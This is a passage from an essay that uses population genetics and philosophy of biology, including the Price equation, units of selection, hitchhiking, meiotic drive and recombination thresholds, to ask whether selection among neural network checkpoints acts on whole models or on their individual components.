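Even so, B isn't what developers selected. Gardner distinguishes the unit of selection, which has the fitness, from the character under selection, which is the trait whose average changes. In the calculation above, each w belongs to a checkpoint, so the checkpoint is the unit and having B is one of its characters. Similarly, a giraffe's neck can be a character under selection even though necks don't reproduce. To treat B as a unit, one has to count the copies that each part leaves.

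### Success between models and within them

Price also extended the equation to populations that consist of groups. Biologists mostly use this form to study altruism, where a trait may help a group while harming the individuals in it that have the trait. It works for components too, with each model as a group and its parts as the members:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + the average, over all models, of Cov(w, z) within each model

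Now w is the number of copies a single part leaves, and z is 1 if the part is of the kind in question and 0 if not. W and Z are the averages of w and z across a model's parts. The first term on the right covers differences between models, and the second covers differences among parts of the same model.

The eight checkpoints have two sites each, so there are 16 parts, and four of them are B. Among the 16 parts of the descendants, six are B. The share has gone from 4/16 to 6/16, a rise of 0.125. (It is half the earlier figure because the second site accounts for only half of the parts.)

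Three of the kept models contain B, and in each of them W = 2 and Z = 0.5. The average of WZ over all eight models is therefore (3 × 2 × 0.5)/8 = 0.375. Subtracting the product of the averages, 1 × 0.25, leaves 0.125, which is the whole change.

The other term, the covariance within models, is zero because w, the number of copies a part leaves, doesn't vary within a model. A and B each leave two copies if the model containing them is kept, and none if it is discarded.

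This zero is exact whatever numbers the example uses. Even if a model had a thousand parts, some useful and some harmful, each would leave the same number of copies. The within-model term is also zero for A. Its share of the parts rises from 4/16 to 8/16, and the entire rise of 0.25 comes from differences between models. Because no part of a model leaves more copies than another (there is no part-specific differential copying), the split gives the same result for a useful part and its useless neighbour.

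A large between-group term does not always mean that selection acts on groups. In Okasha and Otsuka's example, if fast deer survive better than slow ones, a herd with many fast deer will do better than a herd with few, even though each deer's survival depends only on its own speed. But within a mixed herd, the fast deer also outlive the slow ones. Parts of the same checkpoint have no such differences in survival, so A never leaves more copies than the useless part beside it. It would if it were succeeding independently, as a fast deer does.

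### Genes that get more than their share

Some genes leave more copies of themselves than other genes in the same body do. In species with two copies of each chromosome, each copy normally ends up in half of a parent's sperm or eggs. A segregation distorter is a gene that gets into more than half.

Suppose every individual has one copy each of a distorter, T, and the ordinary variant, t. Each individual produces ten successful sperm or eggs, and T is in nine of them, so T's share rises from 50% to 90% in one generation. All the individuals are equally successful and have the same genes, so the term for differences between individuals is zero. Within each individual, T leaves nine copies and t leaves one. If w is the number of copies a variant leaves, and z is 1 for T and 0 for t, the average of wz is 4.5. Subtracting 5 × 0.5 gives a covariance of 2, and dividing that by the average success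 of 5 gives 0.4, which is the entire change.

If one counts individuals instead of genes, the same 0.4 appears as transmission bias, because each parent is half T but its sperm or eggs are 90% T. Whether a distorter spreads by selection or by biased inheritance therefore depends on whether one counts genes or individuals. The choice of unit makes no such difference for whole-model copying, because the transmission term and the within-model term are both zero.

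Searle and de Villena (2022), in *The evolutionary significance of meiotic drive*, describe one of the ways distorters gain an advantage. When an egg forms, the cell divides unevenly into the egg and a polar body, a small by-product with no function. A gene that ends up in the egg more often than its rival gains copies without the mother having more offspring.

A distorter can spread while doing harm because its advantage arises inside the parent. Leigh (1977), in *How does selection reconcile individual advantage with the good of the group?*, notes that such a gene can take over a population even if it increases the death rate. Lewontin describes distorters in mice that selection opposes at two higher levels, the individual and the population. Animals with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the variant. If the variant causes sterility, a small population can also die out if all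 its members come to have two copies.

A harmful component has no such advantage in a checkpoint that developers copy whole, because every part reaches every copy. Such copying is even more equal than ordinary inheritance, which gives a parent's two variants of a gene the same chance of reaching any one offspring but often passes on only one.

### Lewontin on the parts of cells

Lewontin accepted that selection can act on very small things. In one of his examples, experimenters put RNA molecules in a test tube with raw materials and an enzyme that copied them. When they added a substance that interfered with copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. The molecules varied, passed on their differences and left unequal numbers of copies, so they met his conditions by themselves.

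Lewontin reached a different conclusion about kinetosomes, structures at the base of the tiny hairs that some single-celled organisms use to swim. Kinetosomes replicate, so they are inherited, and they matter because they affect the cell's form. But he knew of no evidence that genetic differences among the kinetosomes in a cell made some replicate faster than others. He therefore assigned any selective effect of their variation to the whole organism.

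The same reasoning implies that selection among checkpoints acts on the whole model. The case is stronger here because Lewontin only lacked evidence of unequal replication, which later research might have supplied, whereas copying a file necessarily replicates all its parts equally. His reasoning also applies to useful parts. A kinetosome that improved the cell would become more common, but only because cells containing it did better, just as A would become more common only because models containing it did better.

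The rate of copying matters, and it can differ even among structures of the same general kind. Lewontin contrasted kinetosomes with the mitochondria of the bread mould *Neurospora*. When normal mitochondria and a mutant type, "poky", share a cell, the mutants eventually take over, apparently by suppressing the replication of the normal ones. In another mould, *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle, "red", also spreads inside cells, but cells that contain only the mutant die. Selection among particles favours the mutant but selection among organisms opposes it, so both types persist. A network component could do something similar only if it left more copies than other parts of its own model.

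### When keeping a checkpoint is only culling

So far the developers have discarded models and made descendants, and each step has its own covariance. During the discarding, w is 1 for a kept checkpoint and 0 for the rest, so w̄ = 0.5. For B, the average of wz is 3/8, and subtracting 0.5 × 0.5 leaves a covariance of 0.125. Dividing by w̄ gives 0.25, which is B's entire rise. Copying the survivors adds nothing to it because they all have the same w.

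Godfrey-Smith discusses a case with only the first step, which he calls culling. Some members of a population die of a disease, and one type dies more often because it is less resistant. The surviving population has a different composition, but no members have reproduced. Lewontin's 1980 version excludes this case because it refers to numbers of offspring. The 1970 version can admit it because it mentions survival as well as reproduction, though if culling is enough, heritability is not strictly necessary.

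Godfrey-Smith mostly agrees with the exclusion. He considers culling part of natural selection but not sufficient for it, and his final summary requires different rates of reproduction. He also warns against drawing too sharp a line. Typical cases of natural selection run over many generations, and he sees little point in asking what the shortest part of such a process is that still counts as natural selection.

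Bourrat disagrees. The Price equation works over any period, even one in which nothing reproduces, as long as each survivor counts as its own offspring. An individual that keeps its trait then resembles its "parent" perfectly, and Bourrat calls the population-level measure of this persistence heritability. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* applies the same idea to fitness, which it defines as births minus deaths plus one. By this definition, a checkpoint with no descendants has a fitness of 1 if developers keep it and 0 if they discard it.

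Bourrat supports the proposal with a simulation. Two types survive at rates of 70% and 30%, and each survivor has one offspring, which is equally likely to be either type. Offspring therefore don't resemble their parents, but the hardier type still rises from half the population to a stable majority, because the survivors stay in the population and keep their type. If heritability means only resemblance between parents and offspring, Lewontin's conditions don't cover this change.

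For model development, the distinction depends on what happens to the survivors. A team that releases the best of 31 checkpoints and trains nothing from it has only culled. The same is true if the team cuts 31 checkpoints to ten and then ten to one. These rounds are not two generations of selection, because they produce no new models. Arthur compares this kind of process to a stack of sieves with finer and finer mesh, which lets the smallest beads reach the bottom without making any bead smaller.

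Selecting models becomes more than culling when the team trains new models from the survivors, as happens repeatedly in population-based training. The developers of Soofi S did this on a smaller scale when they resumed training from an earlier checkpoint. Unequal reproduction can also occur without culling, as in the family of IBM's Granite model.

Arthur would describe the Soofi S lineage a little differently. In his account, a single system can adapt without reproducing or belonging to a population if it varies at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each new state is about as durable as the recent ones. He calls this cumulative selection and treats Lewontin's conditions as one version of it. A model comes fairly close to meeting Arthur's conditions when a team keeps changing it and reverses the changes that fail, though the changes are hardly random.

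Cumulative change can achieve far more than culling. Arthur gives the example of a lock with 23 letter wheels and one correct combination. Finding the combination by random guessing, at one guess per second, would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, it takes about ten minutes. Bourrat, who counts culling as natural selection, agrees that persistence alone does not readily produce complex adaptations. Culling eight checkpoints can at most leave the best of the eight, with all the parts it already had.

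## Is a part selected if it did not cause its own success?

B spread from four models to six, and its covariance with reproductive success was 0.25, although it did nothing to help the models that had it. Philosophers of biology have three main ways to decide whether selection acted on a variant like this. Some ask whether the variant helped to cause the differences in reproduction. Others add up each gene's success across all the bodies that contain it. Still others distinguish the things that pass on their structure from the things that interact with the environment. Philosophers have argued over these approaches for decades, but they disagree more about A, which had an effect, than about B, which had none.

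### Accident and correlated response

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith tests Lewontin's wording against nine imaginary cases, two of which resemble the example of the eight checkpoints. In the case he calls "accident", a heritable trait has no effect on survival or reproduction, but individuals with more of it happen to have more offspring, so the trait's average value rises. Developers would get the same result if they chose four checkpoints by lottery and happened to pick the carriers of B.

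In a "correlated response", individuals with high values of a useful trait also have high values of an inert one. Both traits are heritable, so selecting for the useful one increases both. A and B are in the same situation.

Both cases satisfy Lewontin's conditions. Godfrey-Smith compares these conditions with later summaries by the biologists John Endler and Mark Ridley. Endler requires a consistent relationship between the trait and success in surviving or reproducing, and Ridley requires that individuals with some characters be more likely to reproduce. These requirements exclude a lottery, but they are less useful for excluding B, because a checkpoint with B was three times as likely to survive as one without it.

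Godfrey-Smith therefore adds that a trait evolves by natural selection only if variation in that trait helps cause the differences in reproduction. He defines evolution by natural selection as change due to variation that is inherited and causes different rates of reproduction. A meets the causal requirement, but B does not, because the developers would have kept the same four models whatever was at the second site.

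In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished "selection of" the things that a selection process makes more common from "selection for" the property that made them succeed. In these terms, there was selection of models with B, but the selection was for A.

The best argument for the causal requirement is that it helps predict what happens when circumstances change. All eight descendants have A, so B would have no advantage in another round of testing. Someone who knew that B's covariance was 0.25, but not that B owed its success to A, might expect B to keep spreading.

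Godfrey-Smith admits that his requirement is coarse, because it separates only variation that played some causal role, however small, from variation that played none. He accepts that a more precise account of causation would be useful, but thinks the simple version is enough to tell selection from luck.

If B is a harmful passenger that slightly lowers the evaluation score, variation in B affects reproduction, and selection acts against B. Even so, B can still spread because of A. A developer therefore needs to know both whether a part has an effect and whether that effect is helpful or harmful.

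### Can statistics replace the causal requirement?

The philosopher Samir Okasha tried to use probabilities to separate selection from luck. He split each individual's number of offspring into the expected number and the deviation from it. In a lottery that keeps half of the eight checkpoints, each model's expected number of descendants is one, so all of B's gain comes from deviations and counts as drift. If the developers test without error, a model with A has an expected number of two and gets two, so there are no deviations and all of B's gain counts as selection. The method can therefore identify a lottery, but it can't distinguish B from A.

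Godfrey-Smith doubts that comparing actual with expected numbers of descendants always identifies accidents, because an accident can produce exactly the expected numbers. Suppose a disk failure destroys the four checkpoints without part A before anyone has tested them, and the developers make two descendants from each of the others. Every checkpoint then has the number of descendants that people would have expected from its quality, even though quality did not affect the result.

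Okasha also proposed a new test for natural selection, based on the Price equation. With z again showing whether a model has B, let z′ be the share of its descendants that have B. For a discarded model, z′ is the share that would have had B. Lewontin's conditions amount to asking for two positive covariances, one between w (the number of descendants) and z, and one between z and z′. Okasha pointed out that both can be positive while w and z′ are unrelated. He took the covariance between w and z′ to be the fundamental condition and rearranged the equation to match:

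Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′) + E(δ)

As before, δ is the transmission bias, z′ − z. Its average here weights every parent equally, regardless of how many descendants each has. The equation uses relative fitness, which equals w in these examples because the average w is 1.

A change to the example shows why Okasha wanted this version. Suppose further training on a model with A often overwrites B, so only a third of the descendants of the three models with both variants still have B. The model with B alone would always have passed it on if the developers had kept it. Models with B still leave more descendants than the rest, and those descendants are still more likely than others to have B. But only two of the eight descendants have B, down from four of the original eight models.

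The models that the developers kept and the models they discarded have the same average z′, 0.25, so the covariance between w and z′ is zero. By Okasha's formula, selection contributed nothing to the change, and overwriting accounts for all of it.

Okasha defends this result by asking what would have happened without selection. If each of the eight models had left one descendant, B would again have been in two of the eight descendants, one from the three models with both variants and one from the model with B alone. Selection therefore made no difference.

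Godfrey-Smith replies that one could just as well ask what would have happened without any transmission bias. B would then have risen from four models to six, a gain of 0.25, which is the covariance between w and z, not z′. He prefers to write out all three parts of the change:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + Cov(w, δ) + E(δ)

In this example the three terms are 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which add to −0.25. The first comes from differences in reproduction alone, and E(δ) comes from inheritance alone. Cov(w, δ) depends on both, because it is negative only when the models with more descendants are the ones that lose B. Okasha includes it in the selection term, and the usual Price equation includes it in the transmission term. Godfrey-Smith sees no principled reason to prefer either.

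Godfrey-Smith's stronger objection is a case in which the parents do not vary in the trait being tested. Suppose none of the eight checkpoints has B, but further training produces B in half the descendants of any model with A and in no others. B goes from none of the models to four of eight. The covariance between w and z′ is 0.25, so Okasha's condition is met. But no model had B when the developers made their choice, so B can't have influenced it. Godfrey-Smith says that a case like this must involve either luck or hitchhiking on some other trait, which here is A. Okasha's condition leaves out the parents' own trait, so it can't show whether that trait affected their success.

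For B, the causal requirement is the stronger position. Okasha's formula is still useful for estimating how much selection changed the result, and developers who care only about what their next models will contain may want that estimate.

### The gene's-eye view

George Williams in 1966 and Richard Dawkins in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) argued that biologists should follow the success of genes. In a sexual species, each body contains a combination of genes that will probably never occur again, while copies of a single gene can last for thousands of generations. Williams accepted that genes interact in complicated ways, but argued that replacing one variant of a gene with another must still have some average effect on fitness across a population, and that natural selection works through this average.

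Dawkins compared genes to rowers competing for places in a boat. A coach keeps shuffling the candidates into new crews and racing them. A good rower will sometimes lose because of weak crewmates, but after some weeks the same people will keep turning up in the winning boats.

There are two ways to work out such an average for B. The first is to compare the models that have B, which average 1.5 descendants, with those that don't, which average 0.5. B therefore appears to be worth one extra descendant. The statistician Ronald Fisher called this difference the average excess. The second is to imagine replacing B with its alternative, b, in each model while leaving everything else alone. The number of descendants doesn't change, so what Fisher called the average effect of B is zero. For A, both calculations give two extra descendants.

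Williams wrote about substituting one gene for another, which suggests he meant the average effect. On that reading, the gene's-eye view agrees with the causal view that B did not cause its own success. Shuffling the crews matters because it brings the two averages together. A rower who contributes nothing but keeps changing boats will have strong crewmates about as often as anyone else. If the crews never change, he can win every race because his crewmates are strong.

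Williams and Dawkins both accounted for this by defining a gene in terms of recombination. Williams defined it as whatever separates and recombines with appreciable frequency. He noted that if something suppresses recombination, a long piece of a chromosome, or even a whole one, behaves much like a single gene. Dawkins adopted a similar definition and added in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that the entire genome of an asexual organism, such as a stick insect that reproduces without males, can count as a single unit that copies itself.

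When developers copy checkpoints whole, the equivalent of the gene is therefore the whole file of weights, not A or B. The gene's-eye view gives a strong reason to treat genes in a sexual species as separate units, but it gives no such reason for the components of these checkpoints.

### Are gene-level numbers only bookkeeping?

Sober and Lewontin objected in 1982 that biologists can calculate a fitness for every gene, even when selection isn't acting on the gene itself. That fitness may correctly predict changes in the gene's frequency and still be an artifact of the calculation. Their main example was heterozygote advantage, in which individuals with two different variants of a gene do better than individuals with two copies of the same variant.

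Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard case. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant, S, have some protection against it. People with two copies of S have a serious blood disease, and people with two copies of the normal variant, N, have no protection. Suppose that 80% of people with two N's survive to have children, along with everyone who has one of each and 20% of those with two S's. (These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

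If people mate at random, the average survival of each variant depends on how common S is:

| Share of S | Average survival of S | Average survival of N |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 81% |
| 20% | 84% | 84% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |

When S is rare, it is nearly always paired with N, so it does well and spreads. When S is common, it is often paired with another S, so it becomes rarer. The population settles where S makes up 20% of the copies.

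At that point, 1,000 births include 640 people with two N's, 320 with one of each and 40 with two S's. Of these, 128 with two N's and 32 with two S's die before having children. All 160 deaths are related to this gene. Yet S still makes up 20% of the copies among the survivors, and both variants have the same average survival. Someone who looked only at these averages would conclude that there was no selection.

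Sober and Lewontin argued that S has no consistent causal effect on survival. Replacing an N with an S raises a person's chance of survival from 80% to 100% if the other copy is N, but lowers it from 100% to 20% if the other copy is S. They concluded that selection acts on a property of the pair. The average for S summarizes what happened to the pairs.

Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher defended the gene's-eye view in 1988 by arguing that a gene's environment includes the other genes in the same body. A copy of S does better than a copy of N when paired with an N, and worse when paired with an S. These are the effects of one gene in two environments, and biologists routinely average over environments, as when they say that dark moths survive better in polluted woods even though some of the trees there are pale. At the 20% point, selection still acts on S in the gene-level account, but S's gain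 in one environment cancels its loss in the other.

Sterelny and Kitcher thought that the same process could have several adequate descriptions, and that the gene-level one had the advantage of always being available. They denied that there is a further fact about which level is the real target of selection.

Their method works well for the eight checkpoints, even though the developers copy them whole. B can occur in two environments, models with A and models without it. B and b each leave two copies in the first and none in the second. B therefore has no advantage in either environment, and leaves more copies overall only because it occurs more often in models with A. By contrast, A leaves two copies and its alternative leaves none, whether or not B is present.

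So by Sterelny and Kitcher's method, there is selection in favour of A but not B, which matches the causal requirement. But the method also treats A as a unit with its own success, which A could not be in a population that never recombines under the definitions Williams and Dawkins use.

Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, argues that several of the main claims made by Sterelny, Kitcher and their ally Ken Waters are defective, including the claims that selection has no targets and that a gene-level account can explain the causes of every selection process independently of other accounts. The checkpoints suggest why independence is hard to achieve. We can sort B's environments into models with A and models without A only if we already know that A determines which models survive. The developers learn which models are good by testing whole models, so the gene-level account depends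 on information about whole models, which it was supposed to do without.

The same problem arises for components that interact, although models usually have one copy of each component and so have no direct equivalent of heterozygote advantage. An attention head might help when an earlier layer supplies the right information and do harm when it doesn't. Its average effect would depend on which earlier layers were common in the population. Sober and Lewontin would credit the combination for the success, while Sterelny and Kitcher would treat the earlier layer as part of the head's environment. Both sides would predict the same change in the head's frequency.

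### Replicators and interactors

The question is difficult partly because "unit of selection" can refer to different roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) traces how biologists and philosophers came to separate them. Dawkins called the things that make copies of themselves replicators, and the bodies that house them vehicles. In 1980 the philosopher David Hull pointed out that Dawkins's replicators combined two roles, producing copies and affecting their own survival through their influence on bodies.

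Hull kept "replicator" for something that passes on its structure directly. He introduced "interactor" for something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. In natural selection, some interactors multiply and others die out, which causes some replicators to last longer than others. Hull called the lineages that change as a result "evolvers".

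In Hull's scheme, a deer is an interactor because it escapes or fails to escape predators as a whole animal, while its genes are replicators. The checkpoint is likewise the interactor, because the developers score the whole model's answers to test questions, and the result determines what happens to every component. A and B pass on their structure when the developers copy the file, but they don't test either one by itself.

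A alone made the difference between success and failure in this example, but it was the model that succeeded or failed, because A can't interact with the test directly. An attention head passes numbers to the next part of the network, and these affect the score only after the rest of the model has turned them into an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that interaction at one level must not be reducible to interactions at a lower level. The model's interaction with the test meets this condition, so the interactor is the model rather than A.

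The biologist Ernst Mayr thought "interactor" was a poor term because selection is mostly elimination, in which interaction is hard to see. Whether or not he was right about animals, interaction is easy to see in model selection, where developers often keep a record of each model's answers.

The boundary of the interactor is sometimes less clear. In the earlier experiment with pairs of networks, the interactor might be only the generator, whose images determined the score, and the discriminator would then be a passenger. But the discriminator helped to train the generator, so differences between discriminators could affect the scores. The discriminator could therefore meet Godfrey-Smith's causal requirement without being an interactor or playing an active role in the test.

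### Are components replicators?

Dawkins distinguished active replicators, which affect their own chances of being copied, from passive ones, which don't. By this definition, A is active and B is passive. But B differs from Dawkins's passive replicators, which were pieces of DNA that the cell never reads, because a useless attention head normally still runs every time the model does.

He also distinguished germ-line replicators, such as the DNA in a chicken's egg, from dead-end replicators, such as the DNA in its wing. Only a germ-line replicator could be the ancestor of an indefinitely long line of copies. By analogy, every component of a checkpoint that the developers delete is a dead end. So is every component of a publicly released model that nobody ever trains from or copies for further development, even if millions of people use it.

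Whether A and B count as replicators depends on how strictly one applies the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that individual genes are not replicators when linkage disequilibrium is high, because they don't behave as separate units during reproduction. In the example, A and B don't behave as separate units either, because developers copy whole files. The two pass to descendants together every time, even after linkage disequilibrium (D) has fallen to zero, so D doesn't reliably show whether parts are copied separately.

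A whole checkpoint fits the definition of a replicator better than most organisms do. Dawkins denied that a stick insect is a replicator, even if its genome is, because an insect that loses a leg doesn't pass the loss on to its offspring. But if further training damages an attention head, every copy of the new checkpoint has the damaged head. The model can therefore be both the replicator and the interactor, roles that are usually separate in animals.

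According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Dawkins thought natural selection requires replicators, while other accounts require only reproduction. Godfrey-Smith rejects the replicator requirement because replication implies some fixed standard of accurate copying. He thinks selection needs only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation. An attention head that changes a lot in training could meet this condition without being a replicator.

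Accounts based on reproduction need a definition of it. The philosopher James Griesemer requires material to pass from parent to offspring. Copying a file transfers no material, so on this definition neither a checkpoint nor its parts reproduce. Godfrey-Smith proposed a broader definition in 2009, which requires only that we can tell which individual came from which, and roughly where one ends and another begins. A checkpoint easily meets this standard, and so does an attention head, which has a definite place in the file. A circuit is more doubtful, because researchers may disagree about which units belong to it.

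### Three claims about a part

A statement that "selection acted on this component" could mean that the component's frequency changed, that its effects caused the change, or that it competed with other parts of the same model. These claims are separate, and a component can satisfy one without satisfying the others:

| | Did its frequency change? | Did its own effects cause the change? | Did it leave more copies than its neighbours in the same model or body? |
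|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, it rose | Yes | No |
| B | Yes, it rose | No | No |
| A harmful passenger | Yes, it rose | No, they worked against it | No |
| The sickle-cell variant at 20% | No | Its effects cancelled out | No |
| A segregation distorter | Yes, it rose | Yes | Yes |

Counting is enough to show that a component's frequency changed. Gardner's definition of selection, which uses the covariance in the Price equation, requires little more than this, so it includes B. The causal requirement and "selection for" both depend on whether the component's effects caused the change, and to establish that, one has to know what would have happened to its model without it. Parts of one model compete only if they leave different numbers of copies. Lewontin looked for such a difference among the kinetosomes and did not find one.

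Dawkins regarded the alternative variants at the same site as a gene's rivals, so the gene's-eye view is not usually a claim about competition inside bodies. In the checkpoints, A's rival is the variant that occupies the first site in other models. B is at a different site, so A can't take its place, and in a population that copies whole models, the success of one is often good for the other. Even when the sickle-cell variant and its rival are in the same person, they normally have equal chances of reaching each child.

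So selection among whole models can favour A because of what A does, even if A is not an interactor and does not compete with B. But A's effects can spread A without spreading B only if some of A's descendants end up in models without B.

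## How much mixing does selection on parts require?

Many biologists say that selection acts on genes, even though a body copies its genes equally, apart from rare exceptions such as segregation distorters. Developers also copy the components of a checkpoint equally. If these biologists are right, equal copying can't by itself show that selection doesn't act on a model's components.

Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, as Dawkins's coach reshuffled the rowers, so copies of one variant end up with many different sets of other genes. Developers who copy a whole checkpoint only make more copies of the same set of components.

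### Testing a variant in many backgrounds

Geneticists call the rest of the genome a variant's background. Suppose an individual with the ordinary variant a leaves 1, 2, 3 or 6 offspring, depending on which of four backgrounds it has. Variant A adds one offspring in each background.

| | Offspring with A | Offspring with a |
|---|---|---|
| Poor background | 2 | 1 |
| Fair background | 3 | 2 |
| Good background | 4 | 3 |
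| Excellent background | 7 | 6 |
| Average without reshuffling, if A is only in the poor background and a only in the excellent one | 2 | 6 |
| Average with reshuffling, if both are equally common in all four | 4 | 3 |

Without reshuffling, A dies out even though it is better than a in every background, because individuals carrying a leave three times as many offspring as those carrying A. With reshuffling, A spreads because it leaves a third more copies than a. In both cases, each individual copies all its genes equally, so A never gains on the other genes in its own body.

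Mixing also reduces B's hitchhiking on A. Among the eight checkpoints, B rose by 25 percentage points, in proportion to its association with A, the linkage disequilibrium D. If the developers had first paired up models and recombined the two sites freely (c = 0.5), D would have halved on average, and B's expected rise would have been 12.5 points. Five rounds of mixing would have cut B's expected rise to less than one point. A would still have risen by 50 points, because the developers would have kept the models with A.

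Livnat and Papadimitriou (2016), in *Sex as an Algorithm*, compare this to an experiment. To find out whether a new variant beats its rival across all genetic backgrounds, a researcher working with an asexual species would have to insert it into many different individuals. In a sexual species, one insertion could be enough, because mating would spread the variant's copies into a fair sample of all possible combinations. The number of generations this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of genes the variant interacts with. But the variant would have to survive the first few generations, and most new variants don't, even useful ones.

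### When a part's effect depends on other parts

In the table, A adds one offspring in every background. Many variants instead help in some backgrounds and harm in others, which geneticists call epistasis. The attention head that helps only when an earlier layer supplies the right information would be an example of epistasis between components.

Epistasis can make recombination reduce the fitness of offspring. Suppose individuals with neither of two variants leave 1.00 offspring on average, those with one leave 0.95, and those with both leave 1.10. An individual with both mates with one that has neither, and the sites recombine freely. A quarter of the offspring have both variants, a quarter have neither and half have only one, so their average fitness is 1.00, compared with 1.05 for their parents. Without epistasis, the two averages would be the same. Crosses between long-separated strains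 often produce less fit offspring because recombination breaks up combinations of variants that worked well together.

The offspring in such a cross inherit some of their parents' advantages and lose others. *Emergence of clones in sexual populations* (Neher, Vucelja and colleagues, 2012) divides fitness into an additive and an epistatic component. The additive component is the sum of what each variant contributes independently, and offspring get roughly the average of their parents' values. The epistatic component depends on the combination of variants. If it involves many sites, mixing destroys it almost entirely, and the offspring's epistatic value is close to a random draw. Copying a genome whole passes on both components in full.

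So selection multiplies a good combination while recombination takes it apart. Population geneticists have studied for decades which of the two prevails.

### Chromosomes that behave as units

*Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) traces Lewontin's work on this problem. In 1960 Lewontin and Ken-ichi Kojima calculated when selection can hold two interacting sites together despite recombination, and introduced the term "linkage disequilibrium". Lewontin extended the work to five sites in 1964. In 1970 he and Ian Franklin simulated a chromosome with 36 sites in *Is the Gene the Unit of Selection?*

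Franklin and Lewontin's model gave every site a heterozygote advantage, as in sickle-cell anaemia. To see why this ties sites together, suppose every site with matching variants cuts survival by 10% and the losses multiply. A population has two sites and only two kinds of chromosome, AB and ab, in equal numbers. Half the offspring get one of each kind, so neither site matches and all of them survive. The other half get two identical chromosomes, so both sites match and 81% survive. Average survival is 90.5%, compared with 90.25% if all four possible chromosomes (AB, Ab, aB and ab) were equally common.

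Keeping the two sites associated therefore raises average survival by only 0.25 percentage points, and they stay associated only if the recombination rate between them is below 0.0025. With 36 sites, the gain is far larger. A population with two fully complementary chromosomes would have an average survival of about 51%, compared with about 16% for a fully mixed one.

In the simulations, two neighbouring sites were much more strongly associated when their chromosome had many other interacting sites than when they were the only two. With tight enough linkage, most of the population came to consist of two complementary chromosomes, which selection kept or removed as wholes. Franklin and Lewontin concluded that a theory of population genetics could leave out individual sites and describe only whole chromosomes, how they recombine, and what happens when an individual has two matching segments.

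The result depends on strong selection. In the example, a mixed population loses 84% of its offspring, which few species could survive for long. The result also depends on heterozygote advantage, which models usually lack. But it shows that many weak ties can hold a set of parts together even when the tie between any two parts is too weak to do so.

In *On Treating the Chromosome as the Unit of Selection* (1972), Montgomery Slatkin worked out how far along a chromosome selection can keep variants associated. Sites much further apart than this distance change independently. A chromosome much shorter than this distance behaves as one unit, and a long one is more like a row of overlapping units. So the answer to the question in Franklin and Lewontin's title can differ between stretches of the same genome.

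### The critical rate of recombination

In *Competition between recombination and epistasis can cause a transition*, Neher and Shraiman (2009) found that as mixing becomes more frequent, selection shifts from whole genomes to single variants abruptly rather than gradually.

The simulated organisms had 25 to 200 sites, with one copy of each, and lived in populations of 500 to a million. Each population began with a wide range of combinations, as if two long-separated strains had just interbred. An individual's fitness was the sum of small independent effects, one per site, and an epistatic part. In the simpler of two models, each exact combination had its own random epistatic value, so changing even one site produced a new random value. Each offspring was a random mixture of two parents with probability r, and otherwise an exact copy of one parent.

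In one pair of runs with 500 individuals, fitness had a standard deviation of about 7%, all of it epistatic. When r was 0.1, the fittest combinations multiplied into large clones that lasted for many generations. When r was 0.4, nearly every individual was unique, and no combination lasted long.

The reason is a race between copying and mixing. Suppose a combination leaves w offspring per individual, where the population average is 1. A fraction 1 − r of these are exact copies, so the combination grows as a clone only if

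w(1 − r) > 1, or r < 1 − 1/w

A combination with a 10% advantage grows into a clone unless mixing breaks up more than 9% of its offspring. For a combination that doubles every generation, the threshold is half. When the advantage is small, mixing prevents a clone only if it is faster than selection.

The critical rate therefore depends on the best combination in the population. The best of 500 random combinations is typically about three standard deviations above the average, or 21% here. That is a rough guide to the critical rate in these runs, though recombination keeps producing new combinations, some of them better. Doubling the strength of epistasis would double both the best combination's advantage and the critical rate. A larger population also raises the critical rate, but only slowly, because the extremes of a random sample grow slowly with its size.

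Neher and Shraiman identified what selection was acting on from how fast variation disappeared. Below the critical rate, that speed depended on the total differences in fitness between individuals, regardless of the number of sites. Above it, each variant rose or fell according to its own average effect, regardless of the strength of epistasis. In a population with 100 sites, where independent effects made up a tenth of the variance, each site contributed about 0.2%, compared with differences of about 7% between individuals. Selection on variants was therefore much slower than selection on whole genomes.

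Linkage disequilibrium showed the same division. Above the critical rate, it was no larger than chance would produce in a population of that size. Below that rate, there were strong associations across the entire genome, even between sites with no physical linkage. Selection for combinations produced these associations, whereas B's association with A might be an accident of where B first appeared.

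The fittest final populations mixed at slightly below the critical rate. A population that never mixed could only end up with the best genome it had at the start. A little recombination produced better genomes, which then spread as clones. Above the critical rate, epistasis no longer affected selection, and the population often settled on a poorer genome. So anyone who mixed the parts of models enough for selection to act on each part separately might end up with worse models.

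The simulations also suggest what can count as a part. A second model had 100 sites along a chromosome, including three clusters whose sites interacted strongly with one another. In a population of a million, an intermediate rate of recombination split the genome into blocks that matched the clusters. Each block stayed together and changed independently of the others. Higher rates of recombination broke up the blocks too. A block stays together if the advantage of its best version exceeds the rate at which recombination breaks it. For a short piece of chromosome, that rate can be 1% or less, so an advantage of under 1% can be enough.

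This helps explain why the unit of selection can be smaller than a genome and larger than a gene. In species that always reproduce sexually, entire genomes can't form clones, but Neher and colleagues point out that short segments can behave much like clones. They also calculated how long clones take to dominate without any recombination. For a million individuals whose fitness has a standard deviation of 5%, their formula gives about 105 generations. After 210 generations, two randomly chosen individuals would have an even chance of being genetically identical.

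Choosing among checkpoints can be much faster than that. If developers replace all 31 checkpoints with copies of the best one, then w = 31, and under the rule they would have to remix about 97% of the descendants. But remixing would have no effect, because only one parent would be left. Mixing can break linkage only if developers keep at least two different parents, which they could combine by merging, for example.

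### Variants that work well with many others

A variant in a well-mixed population needs mixability, which is its average fitness over all the combinations it could be part of. *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution* (Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2008) introduced the term.

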